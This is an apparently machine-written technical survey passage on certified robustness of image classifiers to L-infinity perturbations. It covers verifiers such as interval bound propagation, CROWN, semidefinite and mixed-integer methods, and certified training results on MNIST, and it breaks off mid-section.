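# Certified robustness of neural networks to L-infinity perturbations, from MNIST to ImageNet

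## What it means to certify a prediction

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an accurate classifier predict the wrong class. They call the altered image an adversarial example. In certified robustness, a program takes a network, an image and a limit on how much the pixels may change, and tries to prove that no change within that limit alters the prediction.

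How often the proof succeeds depends heavily on the images and the limit. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), whose later edition ranks results published up to August 2022, lists a best figure of 93.20% of test images for handwritten digits when each pixel may change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For small colour photographs with a limit of only about 0.03, the best figure is 40.06%.

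### The ball, the margin and the certificate

Write the image as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. The budget, ε, is the most by which any single number may change. The L-infinity ball around x is the set of all inputs that respect the budget:

$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i\}$$

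The L-infinity ball is named after the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. With two inputs the ball is a square, and with three it is a cube. All the values may change at once, each up or down, so the ball contains images with a faint pattern over the whole picture. A scratch that changes even one value by more than ε puts an image outside the ball, and a slight rotation usually does too. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the ball as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and left better notions of similarity to future research.

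Let y be the correct class and let f with a subscript be the network's score for a class. The margin at an input x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x')=f_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y} f_j(x')$$

The network classifies x′ correctly when the margin is positive. A certificate is a proof that the margin is positive everywhere in the ball, or equivalently that its minimum over the ball is positive. A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates.

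Outside a test set, the correct class is unknown, so a verifier has to use the predicted class for y and proves only that the prediction is stable. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a network's prediction can be certified even when it is confidently wrong. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the nearest point where the prediction changes, but that distance may be tiny.

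### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with a single input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The correct class gets the score ReLU(x + 1) and the only other class gets ReLU(x), so the margin is

$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

Let the original input be 0 and the budget 0.5, so the ball is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Since x + 1 is positive throughout this interval, the first term is x + 1. When x is negative, the second term is 0 and the margin is x + 1. When x is positive, the second term is x and the margin is (x + 1) − x = 1. The margin therefore rises from 0.5 at the left end to 1 at the middle, then stays at 1. Its minimum is 0.5, which is positive, so the prediction is robust.

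That argument used the shape of the whole function, which nobody can draw for a network with thousands of inputs. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the verifier that needs the least computation, tracks only a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Here x + 1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and ReLU leaves those limits unchanged. The other neuron receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5 and outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin these limits allow is the smallest first value minus the largest second value, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A bound of 0 does not prove that the margin is positive, so IBP fails to certify this prediction even though it is robust.

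The interval bound is loose because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The first neuron is lowest at x = −0.5, and the second is highest at x = 0.5. For any budget ε below 1, the true minimum is 1 − ε, but the interval bound is 1 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify this network only for budgets below 0.5, although the prediction holds for every budget below 1.

Later sections describe two other ways to close this gap. Linear relaxation tracks how neurons depend on each other, and branch and bound splits the problem into cases. Interval bounds remain important because they are fast enough to compute at every training step.

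### What an attack can show

An attack approaches the same minimum from the other side, by searching the ball for an input with a low margin. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the ball and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)$$

where L is the training loss, which rises as the network gets the answer more wrong, α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. Only the sign of the gradient matters, because the budget limits each value separately: every value takes a full step in whichever direction raises the loss.

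If an attack finds a misclassified image, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that image and measuring its distance from the original. A failed attack establishes much less, because the search may have missed a misclassified image. Suppose PGD starts on the small network at x = 0.2. The margin is flat there, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. The lowest margin it finds is 1, twice the true minimum. Changing one constant in the network can lower the margin by 0.7 everywhere. The margin at x = −0.5 is then −0.2, so the network is wrong at that point, but a search that starts anywhere to the right of 0 still ends with a margin of 0.3. A second start to the left of 0 would expose the error in this one-input network, but with three thousand inputs nobody knows how many starts would be enough.

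The lower bound from a verifier, the true minimum and the lowest margin from an attack always stand in that order. In the original example, with the search stuck at 0.2, they are 0, 0.5 and 1. Counting images over a whole test set turns the ordering of margins into an ordering of percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also finds a certificate at the stated budget. True robust accuracy, the share with a positive margin everywhere in the ball, is the quantity of real interest, and on large networks usually nobody can compute it. A certified image is robust, and a robust image survives every attack within the budget, so

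$$\text{certified}\ \le\ \text{true robust}\ \le\ \text{under attack}\ \le\ \text{clean}$$

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, measured both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for many networks under the same conditions. On the photograph dataset CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, a network that they trained with a mixture of attacks and interval bounds had a clean accuracy of 78.82%, an accuracy under attack of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the last two figures, which are about three points apart. A network of the same design that they trained only against attacks had a higher clean accuracy (88.67%) and a higher accuracy under attack (72.41%). Its certified accuracy was roughly zero, because the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and certified none of the first ten. This second network may well be the more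 robust of the two, but no one has proved it.

### Training against attacks, and a defence that failed

Training against attacks is called adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

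Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at this scale, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. At each training step, they used the attack to perturb the images, then updated the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their networks reached 89% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. To check whether PGD was missing higher losses, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which is decent evidence that gradient methods rarely find a point with a much higher loss. They acknowledged that the ball could still contain an isolated point of this kind.

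De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, describe the difficulty in terms of the loss. Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the point an attack finds, which is only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound computed from a verifier's bounds on the margins, so when this upper bound is small, the true worst-case loss must be small too.

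Accuracy under attack can be far higher than a network's true robust accuracy, as it was for a defence named Ensemble Everything Everywhere. This defence feeds the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several internal layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it on CIFAR-10 from the published code and attacked 100 test images with a budget of 8/255, leaving the defence unchanged throughout. Accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps. It fell to 32.6% when they built the perturbations on a copy of the model that used a simple average in place of the defence's unusual rule for combining layers, then applied them to the real model. Averaging the gradient over the model's random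 noise lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and using more steps with a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%.

Attack results can also understate robustness. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, which Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found. Such mistakes are easy to catch by saving the perturbed images and checking them with a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues now recommend. A claim that no adversarial example exists has no such simple check. Zhang and colleagues also note that adversarial training is the only defence without proofs that has held up. Surviving strong attacks for years justifies some confidence in a method, but it does not certify the prediction for any particular image.

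### Why exact verification is hard

In principle, a verifier could always find the true minimum by checking every combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, outputting 0. Once every state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its minimum quickly. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no method is likely to avoid this growth in general. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Deciding whether the ball contains an input with a margin of zero or less is a problem of this type. NP-complete means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but that a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast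 methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Their proof translates logic into neurons. The starting point is 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem: given a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", can all the clauses be true together? If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes whether a clause holds:

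$$y = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three q's is 1, and 0 if none is. The results for all n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause holds. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n would therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found two gaps in the published argument. The argument did not bound how many digits a solution might need, so checking a solution might not be quick, and its treatment of inputs slightly off 0 or 1 did not quite work. They repaired both parts, so the result stands, and they showed that the problem is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

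Katz and colleagues' problem is to decide whether a bad input exists, whereas a certificate establishes that none does. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes this complementary problem as coNP-complete. A single misclassified image proves a network unsafe, but a proof of safety has to cover every point of the ball.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, the hard cases do not all depend on perfectly aligned weights. Even when a little random noise is added to every weight of a network, no exact verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network. The hard networks in the proof have one hidden layer, and their inputs range over a box, as in an L-infinity ball.

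All of these are worst-case results, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Katz and colleagues themselves proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Trying all 2³⁰⁰ combinations would have been infeasible, but most of the ReLUs did not need splitting. Much of the progress in later sections comes from finding or training networks in which most ReLUs do not need splitting.

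### Kinds of verifier and kinds of certificate

Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns either a certificate or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum margin. If the bound is positive, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it was for IBP on the small network. Li and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between scale and tightness, since the verifiers that run on large networks tend to give loose bounds. They also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no fast verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the largest budget that a complete one would certify.

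Modern complete verifiers use incomplete ones to compute bounds. If a bound is too loose, they split the problem and bound each piece. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that difficult cases often remain out of reach of any reasonable computing budget. Researchers therefore set a time limit, and an image not certified within the limit counts as uncertified. Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 1,800. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the network.

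The certificates so far are deterministic, meaning that the verifier never certifies an input if the ball around it contains an adversarial example. Randomised smoothing produces probabilistic certificates. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class. The verifier estimates from these samples how clearly that class wins, and the certificate may be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses, commonly 0.1%. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the original network. Certified accuracy from smoothing is therefore not directly comparable with deterministic certified accuracy, even at the same budget.

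Even a deterministic certificate is a theorem about a mathematical description of a network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ways the deployed program can differ from that description. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and earlier work has used rounding errors to break robustness claims. The verifier may also have analysed an exported copy of the network that pads or rescales images differently. Benchmark results generally don't account for these problems.

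### The datasets and their budgets

Researchers usually test deterministic L-infinity certificates on a few standard pairings of dataset and maximum perturbation size. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cars. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet and has 200 of its classes. In *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) shrank every image in the full ImageNet, keeping all its classes, so that experiments would need less computation. Certification research uses their 64 × 64 pixel version.

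Papers give the budget either as a decimal on the 0 to 1 scale or as a fraction of 255, since an ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The table lists both forms.

| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Budget, 0 to 1 scale | Budget, in 255ths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.1 | 25.5/255 |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.3 | 76.5/255 |
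| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 0.0078 | 2/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 0.0314 | 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 0.0039 | 1/255 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 1,000 | 0.0039 | 1/255 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images. For TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet, researchers report results on the validation sets, which have 10,000 and 50,000 images, respectively.

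The larger MNIST budget is more than nine times the larger CIFAR-10 budget and over seventy times the budget for the ImageNet variants. A budget of 1/255 is the smallest change an image file can record, so each stored value can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same. For an image with 12,288 values, the ball still contains up to 3¹²²⁸⁸ different image files.

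## MNIST at 0.1 and the first certificates

Exact verifiers such as Reluplex could take hours on a single image, even for a network with a few hundred neurons. Training processes millions of images, so nobody could train a network against its exact worst case. In 2018, two research groups presented looser bounds that were fast enough to compute during training, and both tested them on MNIST with a budget of 0.1. They reported their results as error bounds. A bound of 35% means that no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify more than 35% of the test images, so its certified accuracy is 65%.

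### A semidefinite bound for one hidden layer

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded how steeply the margin can fall inside the ball. Compare the correct class with one rival at a time. In a network with one hidden layer, the margin over that rival is v·ReLU(Wx), where W holds the weights into the hidden neurons and v is the difference between the two classes' output weights. An attacker can move every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The total fall is therefore at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, one per input, at the point of the ball where that sum is largest:

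$$m(x')\ \ge\ m(x)-\varepsilon\max_{\tilde x\in B(x,\varepsilon)}\|\nabla m(\tilde x)\|_1$$

The slopes depend only on which hidden neurons are active. If sᵢ is 1 when neuron i is active and 0 otherwise, the slopes are the entries of Wᵀdiag(v)s. Raghunathan and colleagues let every sᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, including combinations that no input in the ball produces. On the small network of the previous section, the slope is s₁ − s₂, which is always between −1 and 1. The margin at the original input is 1 and the budget is 0.5, so the margin cannot fall below 0.5. This is the true minimum, whereas interval bounds gave 0.

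With hundreds of neurons, the worst choice of s is hard to find. If variables tⱼ between −1 and 1 supply the signs for the absolute values, the quantity to maximise is tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s, in which every term multiplies a t by an s. This closely resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapted the standard approximation for it. They rescaled the s's to run from −1 to 1 and collected them, the t's and a constant 1 in one vector y, so that the objective depends only on the matrix of products yᵢyⱼ. Any such matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), has diagonal entries of at most 1, and has rank 1. Dropping the rank condition leaves a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Allowing more matrices cannot lower the maximum, so the bound on the margin stays valid.

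The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution for each pair of classes covers the whole test set. But solving it took about ten minutes per pair and eight hours per network, far too long for training. Raghunathan and colleagues instead used the dual problem, a minimisation in which any admissible solution, even one that isn't optimal, gives a valid bound on the original maximum. Most of the computation in the dual is finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. They updated the dual variables by gradient descent along with the weights, so each training step also produced a certificate.

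A network with 500 hidden neurons trained this way had a clean error of 4.2%, an error of 16% under PGD and an error bound of 35%. Raghunathan and colleagues also explain why training can tolerate a loose upper bound better than a weak attack. If an attack misses an adversarial example, the computed loss is too low and the optimiser may settle there. A loose upper bound instead makes the loss too high, so the optimiser tends to move towards networks with tighter bounds.

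### Straight lines around a ReLU

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), by the other group, Wong and Kolter, used a relaxation that also works for deeper and convolutional networks. Suppose a ReLU's input y must lie between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is y, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. In either case the ReLU is stable and needs no approximation. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph bends inside the range.

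The graph of a ReLU is convex, so the straight line between its end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), never falls below it. That line gives the upper bound

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l)$$

From below, the output is at least 0 and at least y. Together with the upper line, these two limits enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. For a single lower line, any slope a from 0 to 1 works:

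$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y)\ \ge\ a\,y,\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

When y is positive, ay is at most y, and when y is negative, ay is at most 0. The area between this line and the graph is (a·l² + (1 − a)·u²)/2. This is linear in a, so it is smallest at an endpoint, which is a = 1 if u is at least |l| and a = 0 otherwise.

With every unstable ReLU replaced by a triangle, finding the lowest margin is a linear program, but solving one for every image and rival class would still be too slow. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of this program has almost the same structure as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in training. Each unstable ReLU adds one free number between 0 and 1, and any value gives a valid bound. They set it to u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. This let them compute a bound in a single backward pass, without a solver.

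### Passing the lines back to the input

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, derived a similar backward pass without duality and named it CROWN. It starts at the output, where the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To obtain a lower bound, CROWN replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the inputs to those ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting these sums and repeating the step for each earlier layer leaves a linear function of the image:

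$$m(x')\ \ge\ A\,x'+c\quad\text{for every } x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)$$

Each input can move by ε in the worst direction, so the minimum of the right-hand side is Ax + c − ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of A.

On the small network, the input x + 1 to one ReLU lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so this ReLU is stable and its output is x + 1. The other has an input between −0.5 and 0.5, so the upper line has slope 0.5 and is 0.5x + 0.25. Its output enters the margin with a minus sign, which calls for the upper line:

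$$m(x)\ \ge\ (x+1)-(0.5x+0.25)=0.5x+0.75$$

At the worst input, x = −0.5, the bound equals the true minimum, 0.5. Unlike IBP, CROWN keeps x in the formula until the end, so the two terms partly cancel. For any budget ε below 1, the same calculation gives 1 − ε, which is also exact.

In a deeper network, CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It finds them by treating each neuron as the output and running the same backward pass. The total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

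For each neuron, CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the bounds. On a four-layer MNIST network, this raised the average largest budget it could certify against one randomly chosen rival class from 0.0082, with parallel lines, to 0.0100. The gain was 21%, for less than three times the computing time, but 0.0100 is still only a tenth of the standard MNIST budget. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 26%.

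### Training makes the bound tight

Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network against their bound. It had a clean error of 1.80%, an error under PGD of 4.11% and an error bound of 5.82%. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a clean error of 1.07%, but its error under PGD was 81.68% and its error bound was 100%.

Much of the improvement from 35% to 5.82% probably comes from the deeper, convolutional design. When Wong and Kolter trained a network with Raghunathan and colleagues' single hidden layer of 500 neurons, its error bound was 26%. Raghunathan and colleagues then evaluated both small networks with both methods. The semidefinite method gave an error bound of 93% for the network trained with the linear bound, and the linear method gave 99% for the network trained with the semidefinite bound. Both networks were fairly robust, with PGD finding errors of just 22%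 and 15% respectively, but only the method used to train each network gave a bound low enough to show this.

Training the convolutional network took five hours on one graphics card, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training, mainly because the method needed a separate pass for every input value and every unstable ReLU. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) avoided these passes during training by estimating the required sums from a fixed number of random vectors, so the computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. They also extended the method to residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, and lowered the best error bound on MNIST from 5.8% to 3.1%.

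### Exact answers from integer programming

An error bound of 5.82% and an attack error of 4.11% leave 171 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, settled such cases with a complete verifier. They gave each unstable ReLU a switch δ that must be 0 or 1, and described its output z by four inequalities:

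$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge y,\qquad z\le u\,\delta,\qquad z\le y-l(1-\delta)$$

Setting δ to 1 forces z to equal y, and setting it to 0 forces z to be 0. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities would describe exactly the triangle of the linear relaxation. A mixed-integer solver uses that relaxation to rule out groups of switch settings. When it can't rule out a group, it splits the group into smaller cases.

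Only unstable ReLUs need switches, so Tjeng and colleagues first identified the stable ones. They computed fast interval bounds, then ran a linear program only where a neuron's sign was still uncertain. On a network with Wong and Kolter's design and training, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs remained unstable. The verifier decided every test image, taking 3.5 seconds each on average, and at least half of the images required no branching. The exact error was 4.38%, compared with the earlier linear bound of 5.82%. PGD had missed adversarial examples for 27 images.

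The same design trained against PGD had 546 unstable ReLUs, and verification took 136 seconds per image. Some images reached the 20-minute limit, so Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that the error was between 4.21% and 7.21%. Raghunathan and colleagues' network was even harder to verify, although it had only 500 ReLUs, of which about 298 were unstable. Its error was between 14.36% and 30.81%. The semidefinite bound certified 372 images on which the exact verifier ran out of time.

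A larger convolutional network, also trained with the linear bound, had 48,064 ReLUs, of which only 312 were unstable. Its certified error bound fell from 4.45% to 2.74%, and only one image remained undecided.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Mixed-integer solvers slow down sharply as unstable ReLUs accumulate, so a tighter linear bound would have been very useful. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much tighter these bounds could get. They showed that Wong and Kolter's dual pass and CROWN are the same calculation with different lower lines. Both quickly approximate one linear program, which uses the full triangle for every unstable ReLU. They also proved that no dual approach in this family can give a better bound than that program.

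To find out how close the quick methods came to the best possible relaxation, Salman and colleagues solved the program exactly, including a separate linear program for each bound on each hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of their MNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained with PGD. At a budget of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's quick method gave an error bound of 71.34% for this network, and the best possible relaxation lowered it only to 61.59%. Mixed-integer programming had already shown that the error was at most 34.37%. The figures were much closer for a network of the same design trained for the linear bound, at 18.32% for the quick method, 17.24% for the best relaxation and 14.45% for the exact error.

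A network with one input x between −0.5 and 0.5 shows where the looseness comes from. Its score is ReLU(x) + 0.2 for the correct class and ReLU(x) for the other class, with a separate neuron computing each ReLU. The margin is 0.2 everywhere, but the relaxation draws a separate triangle for each neuron. At x = 0, these triangles allow the correct class's neuron to output 0 and the other neuron to output 0.25, although the two outputs are always equal. The lowest margin under the relaxation is therefore −0.05, and no choice of lines can improve it. Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the error because both ReLUs are stable on each side.

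Salman and colleagues' limit applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately over the range of its input. It doesn't apply to the semidefinite approach, because that approach can account for interactions between neurons. Tjeng and colleagues had pointed out that the triangle is also loose because it uses only the range of a neuron's total input, while the ranges of the separate terms in that sum allow further constraints. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a stronger relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time, and a fast verifier based on it that beats the best possible triangle bound.

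The barrier also hinders training less than it hinders verifying finished networks. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that a training method could produce networks on which a weak relaxation is accurate, and cited interval bounds as an example.

### The last one and a half per cent

Interval training has since overtaken both 2018 methods on MNIST. Mao and colleagues' benchmark uses CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that has become the standard for comparing certified training methods. At a budget of 0.1, they certified 98.26% of test images after training with interval bounds alone. Tightening the final step of the interval calculation with CROWN did not help, giving 98.21%. Their best result was 98.52%, from a method that combines interval bounds with attacks.

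*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reached 98.53% with AD-CERT, which combines interval bounds with guidance from a second network trained against attacks. The table shows the progress as percentage accuracies. The attacks differ between rows, so the figures in the attack column are only roughly comparable.

| Training and verification | Source | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
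|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound, one hidden layer | Raghunathan and colleagues | 95.8 | 84 | 65 |
| Linear bound, small convolutional network | Wong and Kolter | 98.20 | 95.89 | 94.18 |
| Linear bound, larger network, mixed-integer verifier | Tjeng and colleagues | 98.81 | 97.38 | 97.26 |
| Interval bounds, CNN7 | Mao and colleagues | 98.87 | 98.27 | 98.26 |
| AD-CERT, CNN7 | Melis and colleagues | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 |

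AD-CERT beats the best method in the benchmark by one image in 10,000, and the two results come from different verifiers. Melis and colleagues describe performance on MNIST as saturated. Their network misclassifies 75 test images before any perturbation, and AutoAttack fools it on another 70. The verifier fails to certify only two of the images that withstand the attack, so a better verifier could add at most 0.02 percentage points.

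Better training might raise certified accuracy somewhat further. The network that guided AD-CERT withstands AutoAttack on 98.97% of the images, which is 44 more images than AD-CERT certifies. But nobody has shown that it is truly robust on those images, and its certified accuracy is roughly zero, like that of the attack-trained CIFAR-10 network in the previous section.

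## MNIST at 0.3 and training with interval bounds

The linear bounds of 2018 worked poorly at a budget of 0.3. Wong and colleagues' faster version certified about 97% of MNIST test images at 0.1 but only 56.90% at 0.3, where its clean accuracy was 85.13%. The problem was the training method, since the digits are still readable at 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and a change of 0.3 does not confuse the two.

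Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, raised certified accuracy at 0.3 to 91.95%, with a clean accuracy of 98.34%. They trained with interval bound propagation, the loosest of the bounds described so far. They also trained a network with Wong and colleagues' method, which reached a certified accuracy of 73.08% when checked with an exact solver.

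### Centre and radius

For an affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, half the distance between its limits. At the input, the centre is the image itself and every radius is ε. The layer then gives

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A weight of −2 widens an interval exactly as much as a weight of 2, because the attacker may push each input in whichever direction does more harm.

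Suppose a neuron has two inputs, both centred at 0.5 with radius 0.3, weights of 1 and −2, and a bias of 0.2. Its centre is 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.3 and its radius is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so its value lies between −1.2 and 0.6. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to both limits, which gives 0 and 0.6. These limits are exact for a neuron in the first layer. The bounds become loose at the next affine layer, where IBP allows every neuron to take its worst value independently of the others.

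The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On Gowal and colleagues' smallest network, one pass through the training set took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method.

Interval bounds are easy to tighten at the last layer. Suppose a hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores 3h + 1 and the other class scores 2h. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 1 for the correct class and at most 2 for the other, so the margin might be as low as −1. Subtracting the scores first gives a margin of h + 1, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the last layer's weights before they apply the interval bound.

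### The loss and its schedule

These steps yield a lower bound on the margin over each rival class j, written m with an underline. Certified training feeds the bounds into cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, as if they were the network's real margins:

$$L_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{-\underline m_j(\varepsilon)}\Big)$$

This is the loss for a set of worst-case scores, in which the correct class scores as low as the bounds permit and every rival as high as they permit. Lower margins always mean a higher loss, so L_cert is at least as large as the true worst-case loss in the ball. Gowal and colleagues combine it with the loss on the clean image:

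$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{cert}}(\varepsilon)$$

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. On MNIST, this phase lasts 2,000 steps. Over the next 10,000 steps, κ falls steadily to 0.5 or 0 while ε rises to its target. Both then stay fixed until training ends at step 60,000. A lower final κ puts more emphasis on certification and usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

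The gradual increase of ε is essential. In tests at ε = 0.4, no network trained without it exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score from labeling every image "1". The other choices matter less. For the smallest network at ε = 0.4, merging the last layer and using cross-entropy lowered the certified error by a combined 5.15 percentage points, and larger networks gained less.

The target perturbation budget in training can also exceed the budget used in testing. Gowal and colleagues trained a network at 0.4 and tested it at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, because training with the larger budget made the network generalise better to new images.

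Interval bounds are nearly useless on an ordinary network but become surprisingly accurate on one trained with them. At 0.3, they alone certified 91.79% of the test images, the figure later researchers usually quote. An exact solver with ten minutes per image raised this to 91.95%, a gain of only 16 images in 10,000. Gowal and colleagues also tracked the bounds during training on a toy problem with two inputs, where they began far wider than the true range of outputs and tightened as the weights adapted.

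This adaptation leaves the first-layer filters of the trained networks with mostly near-zero weights, and Gowal and colleagues infer that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn. Larger networks help, but their interval bounds grow more from layer to layer, which makes early training harder.

### CROWN-IBP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, addressed this early phase with a hybrid called CROWN-IBP. It bounds each hidden ReLU's input with an interval forward pass, which takes little computation, and runs CROWN's backward pass only for the final margins. The total computation is roughly that of an ordinary forward pass times the number of classes (ten for MNIST), and unlike full CROWN's, it does not grow with the square of the depth.

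The training loss then uses a weighted average of two bounds on each margin:

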